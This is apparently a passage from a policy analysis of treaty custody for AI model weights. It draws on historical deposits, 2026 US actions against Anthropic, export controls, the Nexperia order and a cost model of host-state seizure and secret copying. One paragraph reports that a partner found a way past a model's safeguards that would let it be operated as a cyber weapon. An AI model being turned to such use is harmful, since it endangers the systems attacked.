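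No country is known to have bought any of the uranium, so nobody has tested the release rule or the transit agreements in a crisis. Kazakhstan has not interfered with the reserve, but it has had little reason to. It is the world's largest uranium miner and has no working power reactor that could use the fuel. Making a weapon from the reserve would require an enrichment plant, and moving the uranium there would be hard to hide from the IAEA. A host with its own AI data centres would have far more use for a deposited model than Kazakhstan has for the uranium.

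### The Czechoslovak gold of March 1939

Before the Second World War, Czechoslovakia's central bank moved most of its gold abroad to keep it from Germany. It held some in London through the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), whose treaties protected deposits from seizure even in wartime. The Bank of England stored this gold in its vault under the BIS's name, and the BIS recorded it as Czechoslovakia's.

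German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Three days later, under German pressure, the Czechoslovak central bank's directors ordered the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to the account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. They also ordered the Bank of England to move about 27 tonnes, which the Czechoslovak bank held there in its own name, to the BIS.

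The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) carried out the first order within days. The governor of the Bank of France wanted to stop the transfer, but Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, wanted to keep politics out of the BIS and would not join him. The second order failed because Britain had blocked Czechoslovak assets, and by the end of March Parliament had turned the block into law.

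Both quantities of gold had the same owner and were in the same city, and the same coerced directors signed both orders. Only the gold with treaty immunity went to Germany; the rest stayed in London. The chancellor of the exchequer, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that under the BIS treaties, the government could not stop the Bank of England from obeying the BIS. The immunity therefore blocked the only government that might have saved the gold. Czechoslovakia waited until 1982 to receive 18.4 tonnes of the looted gold that the Allies had recovered after the war.

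Immunity was harmful here only because the host was on the depositor's side. The same treaties would have been useful against a hostile British government, but they protected the gold only from outsiders, and the order came from the depositor.

A custodian of weights could face the same problem even when, unlike in the case of Venezuela's gold, nobody disputes who governs the depositor state. In 1939 the authorised people signed, and a registered cryptographic key would protect no better than a signature if soldiers forced the authorised official to use it. Requiring a second key, held by an official who lives abroad, would make coercion harder. The treaty could also impose a waiting period of several weeks on any release and let the custodian refuse instructions while foreign troops occupy the depositor's capital. A waiting period would delay legitimate requests too, so it should not apply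 to moving the weights to an agreed backup site.

### What made the deposits hold

| Deposit | Time held | Host's own use for it | What triggered release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian assets in London | Mostly under a day, with some left in 1996 | Money, but only by taking it openly | Algeria certified that the hostages had left | Release as agreed |
| Security account in the Netherlands | Decades, from 1981 | Money, but only by taking it openly | A tribunal award | Payments made, but Iran stopped topping it up |
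| Iranian funds in Qatar | Since September 2023 | Possible compensation for war damage | American approval of each purchase | No money released |
| Uranium in Kazakhstan | Since 2019 | Little | The IAEA finds that a buyer meets the conditions | No sales so far |
| Czechoslovak gold at the BIS | Until March 1939 | None | An order from the depositor | Loss to Germany |

Automatic release helped when the trigger was hard to fake or force. Algerian crews flew the hostages out, so Algeria knew whether they had left. The Dutch account paid out when a tribunal ruled, whether or not Iran agreed. Release from the Qatar account was not automatic, and the party with the veto used it. The BIS released gold almost automatically, but the trigger was a signature that an occupying army could obtain.

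A custody treaty should tie each release to an event that all the depositors can observe independently. For example, it could allow a backup copy of a treaty checker to start running if the main site has been offline for 14 days. Each depositor can confirm the outage from its own capital. If the treaty instead allowed the backup to start when the host had "acted in bad faith", someone would have to decide what bad faith means, and the depositors would probably disagree just when they needed the copy.

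How much we can learn from a successful deposit depends on how long it lasted. Suppose a host has a 5% chance each year of interfering with a deposit. A one-day escrow would succeed about 99.99% of the time, so the success in January 1981 is almost no evidence of whether Britain would be a safe host for ten years. Even a 15-year deposit would survive about 46% of the time at that rate. The money that stayed in London until the 1990s is better evidence than the one-day transfer, but it is still weak, especially as Britain had little to gain by taking it.

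### What these deposits cannot show about copying

These cases show how third parties handle access and release, but they don't test whether a host would keep a secret, because none of these hosts could benefit from the asset and still leave it in place. If Britain had spent Iran's money, the account would have been short when Algeria asked for it. An IAEA inspector can count the uranium cylinders in Oskemen and check their seals. But a host could copy a model while keeping the original safe and following every release rule, and its record would look as good as the Netherlands'.

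Cancellation also worked because the money could be returned. If the hostage deal had collapsed, the United States would have recovered the assets, leaving both sides roughly where they started. Withdrawing a model would not undo any copying done while the custodian held it.

Harack and colleagues propose brief visits to a neutral site, which come closest to the one-day escrow of 1981. Such visits would protect the weights well against a host that changed its mind years later, but not against one that had planned to copy the model from the start.

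## What governments have ordered holders of AI models to do

In 2026 the US government twice tried to control how Anthropic supplied its Claude models. In February the Pentagon threatened to force the company to drop its limits on military use. In June the Commerce Department forbade it to offer two of its models to foreigners without a licence. These cases are more direct evidence of how a government would treat an AI model than cases involving gold, uranium or bank deposits. However, Anthropic is a private American company on US soil and has no immunity, so the government could give it orders much more easily than it could a treaty organisation. No government is known to have taken the weights of a company's model.

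### What the Defense Production Act allows

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, but in January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or face an order under the Defense Production Act.

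The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that whether the government can use the act against Anthropic depends on what it demands. The act contains two main powers. The first lets the government make a company fill its orders before anyone else's, which agencies do regularly. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract, or allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has barely used it since.

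| Demand | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | Well established |
| Supply the model without the contractual limits | Contested, but the wording on allocation helps the government |
| Retrain the model to remove its safeguards | Contested, and harder for the government |
| Hand over the weights | Untested |

Hegseth probably had the second demand in mind. The government could argue that Claude without the limits is the same product on different terms, since the weights stay the same. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it doesn't offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under the act's regulations, a company may normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that if Congress had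 meant to make companies produce things they don't ordinarily supply, it would have had to say so clearly. Some government agencies read the act more broadly.

A retrained model looks much more like a new product. In 2016 a New York judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government would have a stronger case against Anthropic because the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion. But Anthropic could also argue that training a model is speech protected by the First Amendment. American courts have not settled whether it is.

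Rozenshtein does not discuss an order to hand over the weights. Anthropic could object that it sells the use of Claude, not the file, while the government could answer that the file already exists, so nobody would have to build anything. A custodian would find this objection harder to make, because releasing weights under agreed conditions is part of its job, and the government could claim that it was only changing the conditions. The custodian's better defence would be a treaty that made it immune from such orders.

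According to Rozenshtein, a company would probably obey an order under protest, because refusal is a crime, and ask a court to suspend it within days. That works for an order to provide a service, which the company can stop providing if it wins, but not for an order to hand over the weights.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

No order under the act is known to have followed. Instead, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department. Hegseth gave formal notice on 4 March under two statutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it had by then agreed to drop every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Before the designation, Rozenshtein had pointed out that the two threats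 were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was so important that the government had to compel access to it, and the other that it was too risky to use.

Anthropic challenged both designations and won one case. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation". The judge permanently blocked that designation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to keep treating the ban as in force, because the government needed to win only one of the two cases.

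The majority in Washington held that it did not matter whether Anthropic meant any harm. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

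Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

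The majority's reasoning could apply to a custodian, which exists to refuse uses that the depositors have not agreed on. A government that wanted an unrestricted model could treat those refusals as a security risk, whatever the custodian's motives. But any depositor could share the Pentagon's worry about updates, since whoever can update a treaty checker can also weaken it. The custodian could address that worry by making updates technically impossible without a key from each depositor.

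### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received no specific details of the government's security concern.

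Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a notice that imposes a licence requirement on a named company without a published rule. The Commerce Department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but is-informed letters do not need their approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that no other department had formally reviewed Lutnick's letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

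Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that concern, but it finds no precedent for using these provisions against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

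Anthropic could not tell in real time which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. A custodian with two or three depositors would know who they were, so a similar order could cut off one of them and leave the others with the model.

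On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for use by a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the restriction until 30 June, when the department withdrew the licence requirement, ending the restriction after 18 days. S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal.

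### Why the government acted

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. He said a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that would let users operate it as a cyber weapon. According to the government, it acted only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts and considers the facts unclear.

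Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he did not publish the evaluation. Lifting the rule for Mythos first fits the government's account, because Fable was the model on general sale. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The government may have had both a real security concern and a grudge, and the evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

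It matters to a custodian that a government could act on disputed facts before anyone outside had checked them. A depositor state that feared what a treaty checker might reveal about it could similarly call the model dangerous. The treaty should therefore name an outside technical panel to test such claims, and should specify what happens to the model until the panel has finished.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

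When someone abroad sends Claude a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The dispute is whether letting a foreigner use a model "releases" the technology in this sense.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that remote access to a model is probably not an export, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that the opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access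 Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. The Commerce Department would hardly have needed the bill if it already had that power. Congress had not enacted it by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model to imitate it using the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Working out the source code is possible but laborious, and export law does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version that runs as a deemed export. Rozenshtein describes another theory, under which certain answers would themselves be controlled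 technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. That theory might justify blocking some answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking every answer to every foreigner.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The withdrawal a week later may have left the court with little to decide. The government can still rely on its theory, which no court is known to have rejected. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

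The dispute matters less for a vault that stores the weights themselves. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the actual technology, and Harvard Law Review also concludes that access to weights is probably a release. A depositor has a good argument that nothing is being exported if it only sends questions to a checker, but not if it wants a copy of the file.

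### How US rules could follow weights into a foreign vault

The origin state, whose company made the model, can keep some legal control after the weights leave its territory. American export rules cover the first shipment and also what the recipient does next. Suppose an American company deposits its weights in a vault in Luxembourg. The rules have a separate term for each later step:

| What happens | Term in US export rules |
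|---|---|
| The company sends the weights to Luxembourg | Export |
| The vault sends them to India | Re-export |
| The vault passes them to a laboratory in Luxembourg | In-country transfer |
| An Indian engineer at the vault opens the file | Deemed re-export |

These steps need American permission only if the rules require a licence for that item, destination or use. The rules briefly required one for some weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most powerful models to the export control list as entry 4E091. The rule left out models whose weights anyone could download, but it covered some weights made abroad with advanced American chips, so a model could have fallen under American law even if no American had worked on it.

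The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it. It rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed both the entry for weights and the part that covered foreign-made weights. Since then, no general American rule has required a licence for a file just because it contains model weights. Restrictions on embargoed countries and on dangerous uses can still apply.

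A custodian cannot rely on this, because an is-informed letter can impose a new requirement on the day it arrives. Lutnick's letter already named re-exports and in-country transfers. If the custodian ignored such a letter, its host state might protect it from an American court order, but the US government could still stop American companies from selling it chips. Publishing the weights would take them outside the rules, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), but nobody wants to publish a model that needs a custodian.

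The November rule could also restrict how the vault uses its chips. Foreign data centres need a licence to give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, remote use of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule covers chips already installed abroad if their use later changes. A treaty checker that runs on a few dozen chips would stay far below the limit, but a vault that also trained large models for a Chinese depositor might exceed it. Holland & Knight reports that, under an older control, a data centre may also need a licence if a company from one of these countries uses more than half of its computing power.

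The rule also narrows the choice of host by requiring licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and meets reporting requirements. Singapore or Brazil might otherwise seem a natural neutral location. BIS has also warned that it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion, which would put pressure on the host government as well as the custodian.

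The depositors should therefore get the origin state's permission before the weights leave. The custody treaty could list every permitted release, including a move to a backup site, and treat each as already licensed. In the United States, Congress would probably have to write these permissions into law, because otherwise a later commerce secretary could override them with another letter to the vault's American supplier.

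### Chinese export law

China could make a similar claim over a Chinese model. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology, services and related data as well as goods, and applies to re-exports. A separate catalogue lists technologies that need an export licence. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added technology for recommending content to individual users to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos.

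The catalogue restricts several AI technologies, including some for speech, but has no general entry for model weights. China has let its companies publish powerful models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights within days, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

Beijing could change this quickly. Article 9 of the law lets the government impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years. Article 12 requires an exporter to get a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities notify the exporter of a risk to national security. Such a notice is very close to an is-informed letter. China may also retain an interest in companies that move abroad. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before the American company Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The following month, China's commerce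 ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports.

A model that American and Chinese laboratories built together could fall under both systems. Each government could then block a release the other had approved, even if the host kept all its promises.

### The Dutch order against Nexperia

A small, law-abiding host can use emergency powers against a foreign owner, as the Netherlands did with Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Nexperia belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech and makes simple chips that carmakers need in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets, technology or parts of the business without his approval. The government did not make it public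 until 12 October.

The minister cited serious management failings at the company and a risk that Europe would lose technology and chips it might need in an emergency. Wingtech called the order politically motivated. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape US trade restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

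Nexperia's European managers had gone to court separately. On 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. It also placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer control it.

China had already banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October. Those operations finish most of the company's chips, so several carmakers soon ran short of them and some cut production. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November after talks with Beijing, but the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company and kept Zhang suspended.

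Karremans's order was comparable to forbidding the removal of model weights, and the court's order to taking control of them away from their owner. Neither order changed ownership, and both relied on ordinary Dutch law not written for AI. A depositor should therefore check a host's old emergency laws and the powers of its company courts, as well as any law on seizing AI models, especially if the custodian is a foundation or a company.

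A Dutch judge might decide that weights are not "goods" under the 1952 act, but the court's power over a company's directors does not depend on what the company holds. If one depositor told the court that the custodian's director was secretly working for the other depositor, the court could replace the director within days, and the replacement might have authority to move or release the weights. A treaty body with immunity could refuse to appear, but a private custodian would depend on the depositors' keys to stop a court-appointed director from releasing anything.

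## When seizure would pay, and what changes that

A host state that behaves well for years may still find a moment when taking the weights looks worthwhile. A simple inequality describes that moment. The host gains from seizure if

q × V + D > C

- q is the chance that the host can use what it takes
- V is the value to the host of a usable copy
- D is the value to the host of denying the weights to others
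- C is the cost the host expects in retaliation, lost business and legal liability

Suppose V is 100, D is 10 and C is 40. These values, and all others given below for the four terms, are invented and have no unit. If the weights sit on the custodian's disks in readable form, q might be 0.9. The host then gains 0.9 × 100 + 10 = 100, which exceeds the cost of 40. If the disks are encrypted and the keys are abroad, q might be 0.1. The gain is then 20, less than the cost, so the host does better to leave the weights alone.

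If a war breaks out nearby and V rises to 500, seizing even the encrypted weights brings 0.1 × 500 + 10 = 60, which makes seizure worthwhile. With D at zero, the gain is still 50, and q would have to fall below 40 ÷ 500 = 0.08 before seizure stopped being worthwhile.

Because q multiplies V, lowering q through better encryption matters more as V rises. Cutting q by 0.05 reduces the host's gain by 5 in ordinary times and by 25 in the crisis, while a fixed penalty of 25 reduces it by 25 in both.

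### What the host would gain

V depends on what the host could get without stealing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. But a host saves little by seizing a closed model's weights if a free model does the job almost as well.

The gap between closed and free models is wide for some jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, the Chinese model with published weights. It achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 software flaws, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of about 20. A host under cyberattack might therefore want a deposited closed model much more than it did in peacetime. V falls as a model ages and free ones catch up.

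A treaty checker is different, because a thief would want it mainly to learn which violations it misses. A host that has not signed the treaty has little use for that knowledge unless it can pass it to a state that has signed.

D covers more than spite. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, describe how states use global economic networks to gather information (the panopticon effect) or to cut adversaries off (the chokepoint effect). Both depend on hubs, the few points that most of the traffic passes through. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A shared depository would be a hub by design. Its host could copy the model, or threaten to stop the checks unless the depositors dropped a tariff.

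Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it, so location alone does not give a state this power. The United States had both for collecting data from internet companies, but it had no institution that could make those companies cut other states off. Depositors can therefore learn something about a host's likely conduct from its statutes and the size of its intelligence service.

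### Why secret copying is cheaper

The 40 in the example is what a host loses by seizing the weights openly. A host that secretly copies them doesn't deny them to anyone, so D is zero, but it takes that loss only if someone finds out. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected loss falls from 40 to 4.

Copying is then worthwhile even in ordinary times and even with encryption, since 0.1 × 100 = 10. A host can therefore have good reason to copy the weights secretly even when it has no reason to raid the vault. To prevent this, the depositors would have to reduce q below 0.04 in ordinary times and below 0.008 in the crisis. A real operation would also cost money and might fail, which helps the depositors a little.

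The inequality also treats a government as a single, careful decision-maker. In the Crypto AG affair, a few Swiss intelligence officers kept the secret from ministers, and other companies suffered much of the damage when it came out. Officials who expect to get the credit for stealing a model but little of the blame face a smaller C than their country does.

### Why a host's promise is hard to believe

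A host state has good reason to promise good behaviour while it is competing with other countries for the vault. Its interests change once the weights are on its territory. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this problem the "obsolescing bargain". For example, a government offers a mining company generous terms, then tightens them after the company has sunk its money into the mine.

Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note to clients, applies the same reasoning to AI data centres, which companies cannot move once they have built them. The logic is sound, though the firm sells advice on this risk and so has an interest in stressing it. The risk of losing access is smaller for weights, because a file can be sent abroad over a network. The risk to secrecy is greater, because a host can copy the file on the day it arrives, whereas a mine takes years to build and the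 bargain shifts slowly.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling pointed out that a company's "right" to be sued is a power to make promises, since nobody would lend to a borrower they could not sue. A host state that accepts binding arbitration gains the same power. Its promise not to seize the weights is believable only if breaking it would still harm the host years later, under a different government.

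The depositors also have a commitment problem. If they punish the host after a theft, they lose trade and goodwill without making the model secret again. A host that thinks they will protest for a month and then settle will expect C to be low.

### Seven measures in the same crisis

The table starts with the crisis case, where V is 500, D is 10, C is 40 and the keys are already abroad. Each later row adds one measure to that case.

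| Measure | Invented change | Host's gain | Host's cost | Does seizure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys held outside the host | q falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Treaty immunity | C rises to 55 | 60 | 55 | Yes |
| A host with little use for the model | V falls to 200 | 30 | 40 | No |
| Retaliation agreed in advance | C rises to 80 | 60 | 80 | No |
| Hardware that erases its keys when opened | q falls to 0.04 | 30 | 40 | No |
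| A second site | D falls to 0 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| A right to leave | D falls to 0 and C rises to 45 | 50 | 45 | Yes |

The answers in the last column depend on the numbers chosen. If the keys were not held abroad, the gain from seizure would be 460, and none of the other measures would be enough alone. Treaty immunity and a second site each fail in the table, but together they would make seizure not worthwhile, with a gain of 50 against a cost of 55.

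#### Treaty immunity

Immunity raises C by giving the depositors a legal claim and grounds for lawful countermeasures. It also removes some of the institutions that Farrell and Newman consider necessary. An official with no legal power to enter the vault must first persuade someone senior to break a treaty, and each person who has to agree might refuse or leak the plan.

Legal protection fails against a host that is willing to pay compensation. According to Quinn Emanuel, the usual remedy under an investment treaty is money, not an order to reverse what the state did. A custody treaty could promise more, but no order can undo copying, so the depositors would probably still receive compensation. If a tribunal based the award on what the model cost to develop, it might be a few hundred million dollars, which a rich government could regard as the price of buying the weights.

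#### A host with little use for the model

Choosing such a host lowers V. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), citing Epoch AI, reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. The paper adds that data centres in most countries lack the chips for advanced models. A country without those chips might be unable to run a stolen frontier model at any useful scale.

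But the host can sell a copy, or give it to an ally in return for protection. V is then whatever the buyer will pay, which may be far more than the model is worth to the host. A lack of chips also does little to protect a checker that runs on a few dozen. The measure doesn't change D either, because a country with no data centres can still cut the power.

#### Retaliation agreed in advance

This also raises C and partly solves the depositors' own commitment problem. The treaty could make the suspension of chip sales to the host automatic after a proven breach, so that nobody has to make that hard decision afterwards. A bond is more convincing. The host pays a large sum at the start and loses it if an outside panel finds a breach. The money would have to stay outside the host's territory, under release rules as precise as those of the 1981 hostage escrow.

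In a later Foreign Affairs essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman argue that powers other than the United States now have their own chokepoints. More depositors could therefore threaten a host with measures that hurt. China's export ban hurt in the Nexperia case, and the Dutch minister suspended his order within seven weeks of it.

That order was public, however, and secret copying is harder to deter. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, doubling the penalty from 40 to 80 raises the expected penalty only from 4 to 8, while the host stands to gain 50 in the crisis. Retaliation also depends on the depositors staying united. If the host copied the model for one of them, that depositor would deny the breach and might shield the host from the others.

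#### Keys held outside the host

Keeping the keys abroad lowers q, and lowers it most while the weights are only in storage. To run the model, the key holders must send keys to chips inside the host's territory, where the people who maintain those chips also live.

Suppose the host's police detain an engineer's brother and tell the engineer to install altered software during the next maintenance visit. The key holders receive what looks like a normal request and send the keys. The model runs and the checks go ahead, but the software secretly copies the decrypted weights. Requiring technicians from every depositor to be present would help, because the host would have to coerce or deceive several people from different countries. The host could also pressure a key holder abroad who has family or property in its territory.

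Some chips can prove to a distant key holder which software they are running, which would expose the engineer's version. But Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on one such system, that its protection depends on whoever physically hosts the machine not attacking the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that work only if someone can attach a device inside the computer. It considers tightly guarded data centres safer for that reason, but a host state can order the guards to let it in.

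#### Hardware that erases its keys when opened

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip, its memory and a second processor that supervises it inside a tamper-proof case. If anyone tried to open the case, it would wipe the secrets inside, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Such a case would lower q while the model is running, which is when keys held abroad protect it least. It would also make copying harder to hide, because the depositors would see the machine stop.

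If the depositors have to send a command to wipe the keys, the host can try to block the erasure by cutting the cable before its officers go in. Petrie and colleagues avoid this with a response that needs no outside signal and that nobody can trigger from a distance.

They also suggest that the chips could stop working unless they receive an approved update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Cutting the cable would eventually stop the model too. But a host that seized a working machine just after an update could keep running the model for almost three months. If the interval were one day, the host would have less than a day, but an ordinary cable fault could shut down the treaty checks.

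The updates also give power to whoever approves them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that remote disabling concentrates control in the few states that produce chips, above all the United States. A Chinese depositor might therefore gain protection from the host but become vulnerable to the United States. Petrie and colleagues would let a group of states approve changes jointly, which is fairer, but if approval had to be unanimous, any member could stop the model.

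The bigger weakness is that the full system is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a similar "secure weight module" and suggests using it in multilateral verification. It also calls protecting weights from the most capable adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. Depositors should not rely on a q as low as 0.04 until specialists from rival states have tried to break such a case and failed.

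The enclosure can even help a host that only wants to deny the model to others. The host's agents could damage the enclosure so that it erases the weights, then blame a careless technician. The depositors would lose the copy on that machine even though no one had stolen it.

#### A second site

A spare copy in another country brings D close to zero, because the host gains no leverage from stopping a model that can restart there. No chip design offers this protection. Asad and colleagues write, "Availability cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch".

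A spare also protects against dangers the host did not cause. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026.

But a second site leaves q and V unchanged at the original site and gives another government the chance to copy the weights. The AI news site Transformer quotes Yusuf Mahmood of the research organisation RAND, who expects American companies that build abroad to find it "significantly harder" to secure their weights. The two sites should also be in countries that do not take instructions from the same ally, because otherwise that ally could have both closed.

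#### A right to leave

If depositors can leave at any time, the host has less to bargain with, so D falls. C rises slightly, because a host that misbehaves loses the vault and any fees and prestige that came with it.

The right fails if the host closes its border when the depositors want to leave. It also cannot keep the weights secret if the host has already copied them. Leaving also involves more than sending a file. Brookings warns that host states could gain leverage over the United States during diplomatic disputes, and that the expense of relocating data centres would make this leverage hard to undo. A depository is much smaller than a commercial data centre, but it still needs chips, power and a new treaty at its new site. The right is therefore worth most to depositors that already have a second site and can leave within a day.

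### Do law and reputation restrain hosts?

Those who trust hosts can point to decades in which police stayed out of UN buildings in Geneva, Vienna and New York. They can explain this restraint with Farrell and Newman's argument that the more a state exploits its hubs, the more others will try to avoid them or build their own. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same point.

Woodward and Rogoyski use the example of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. This possibility was enough for Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. A host state that wants to keep a depository, and perhaps attract a tribunal or a development bank, has good reason not to alarm the institutions it hosts.

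Law can also restrain a powerful state. Farrell and Newman write that the United States never used its dominance of the internet to cut other countries off, because it had no legal mechanism for doing so and several administrations believed that open networks served American interests better. A host that has no law for commandeering a vault, and has promised by treaty not to pass one, would face a similar obstacle.

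### Or does a host under enough pressure take what it wants?

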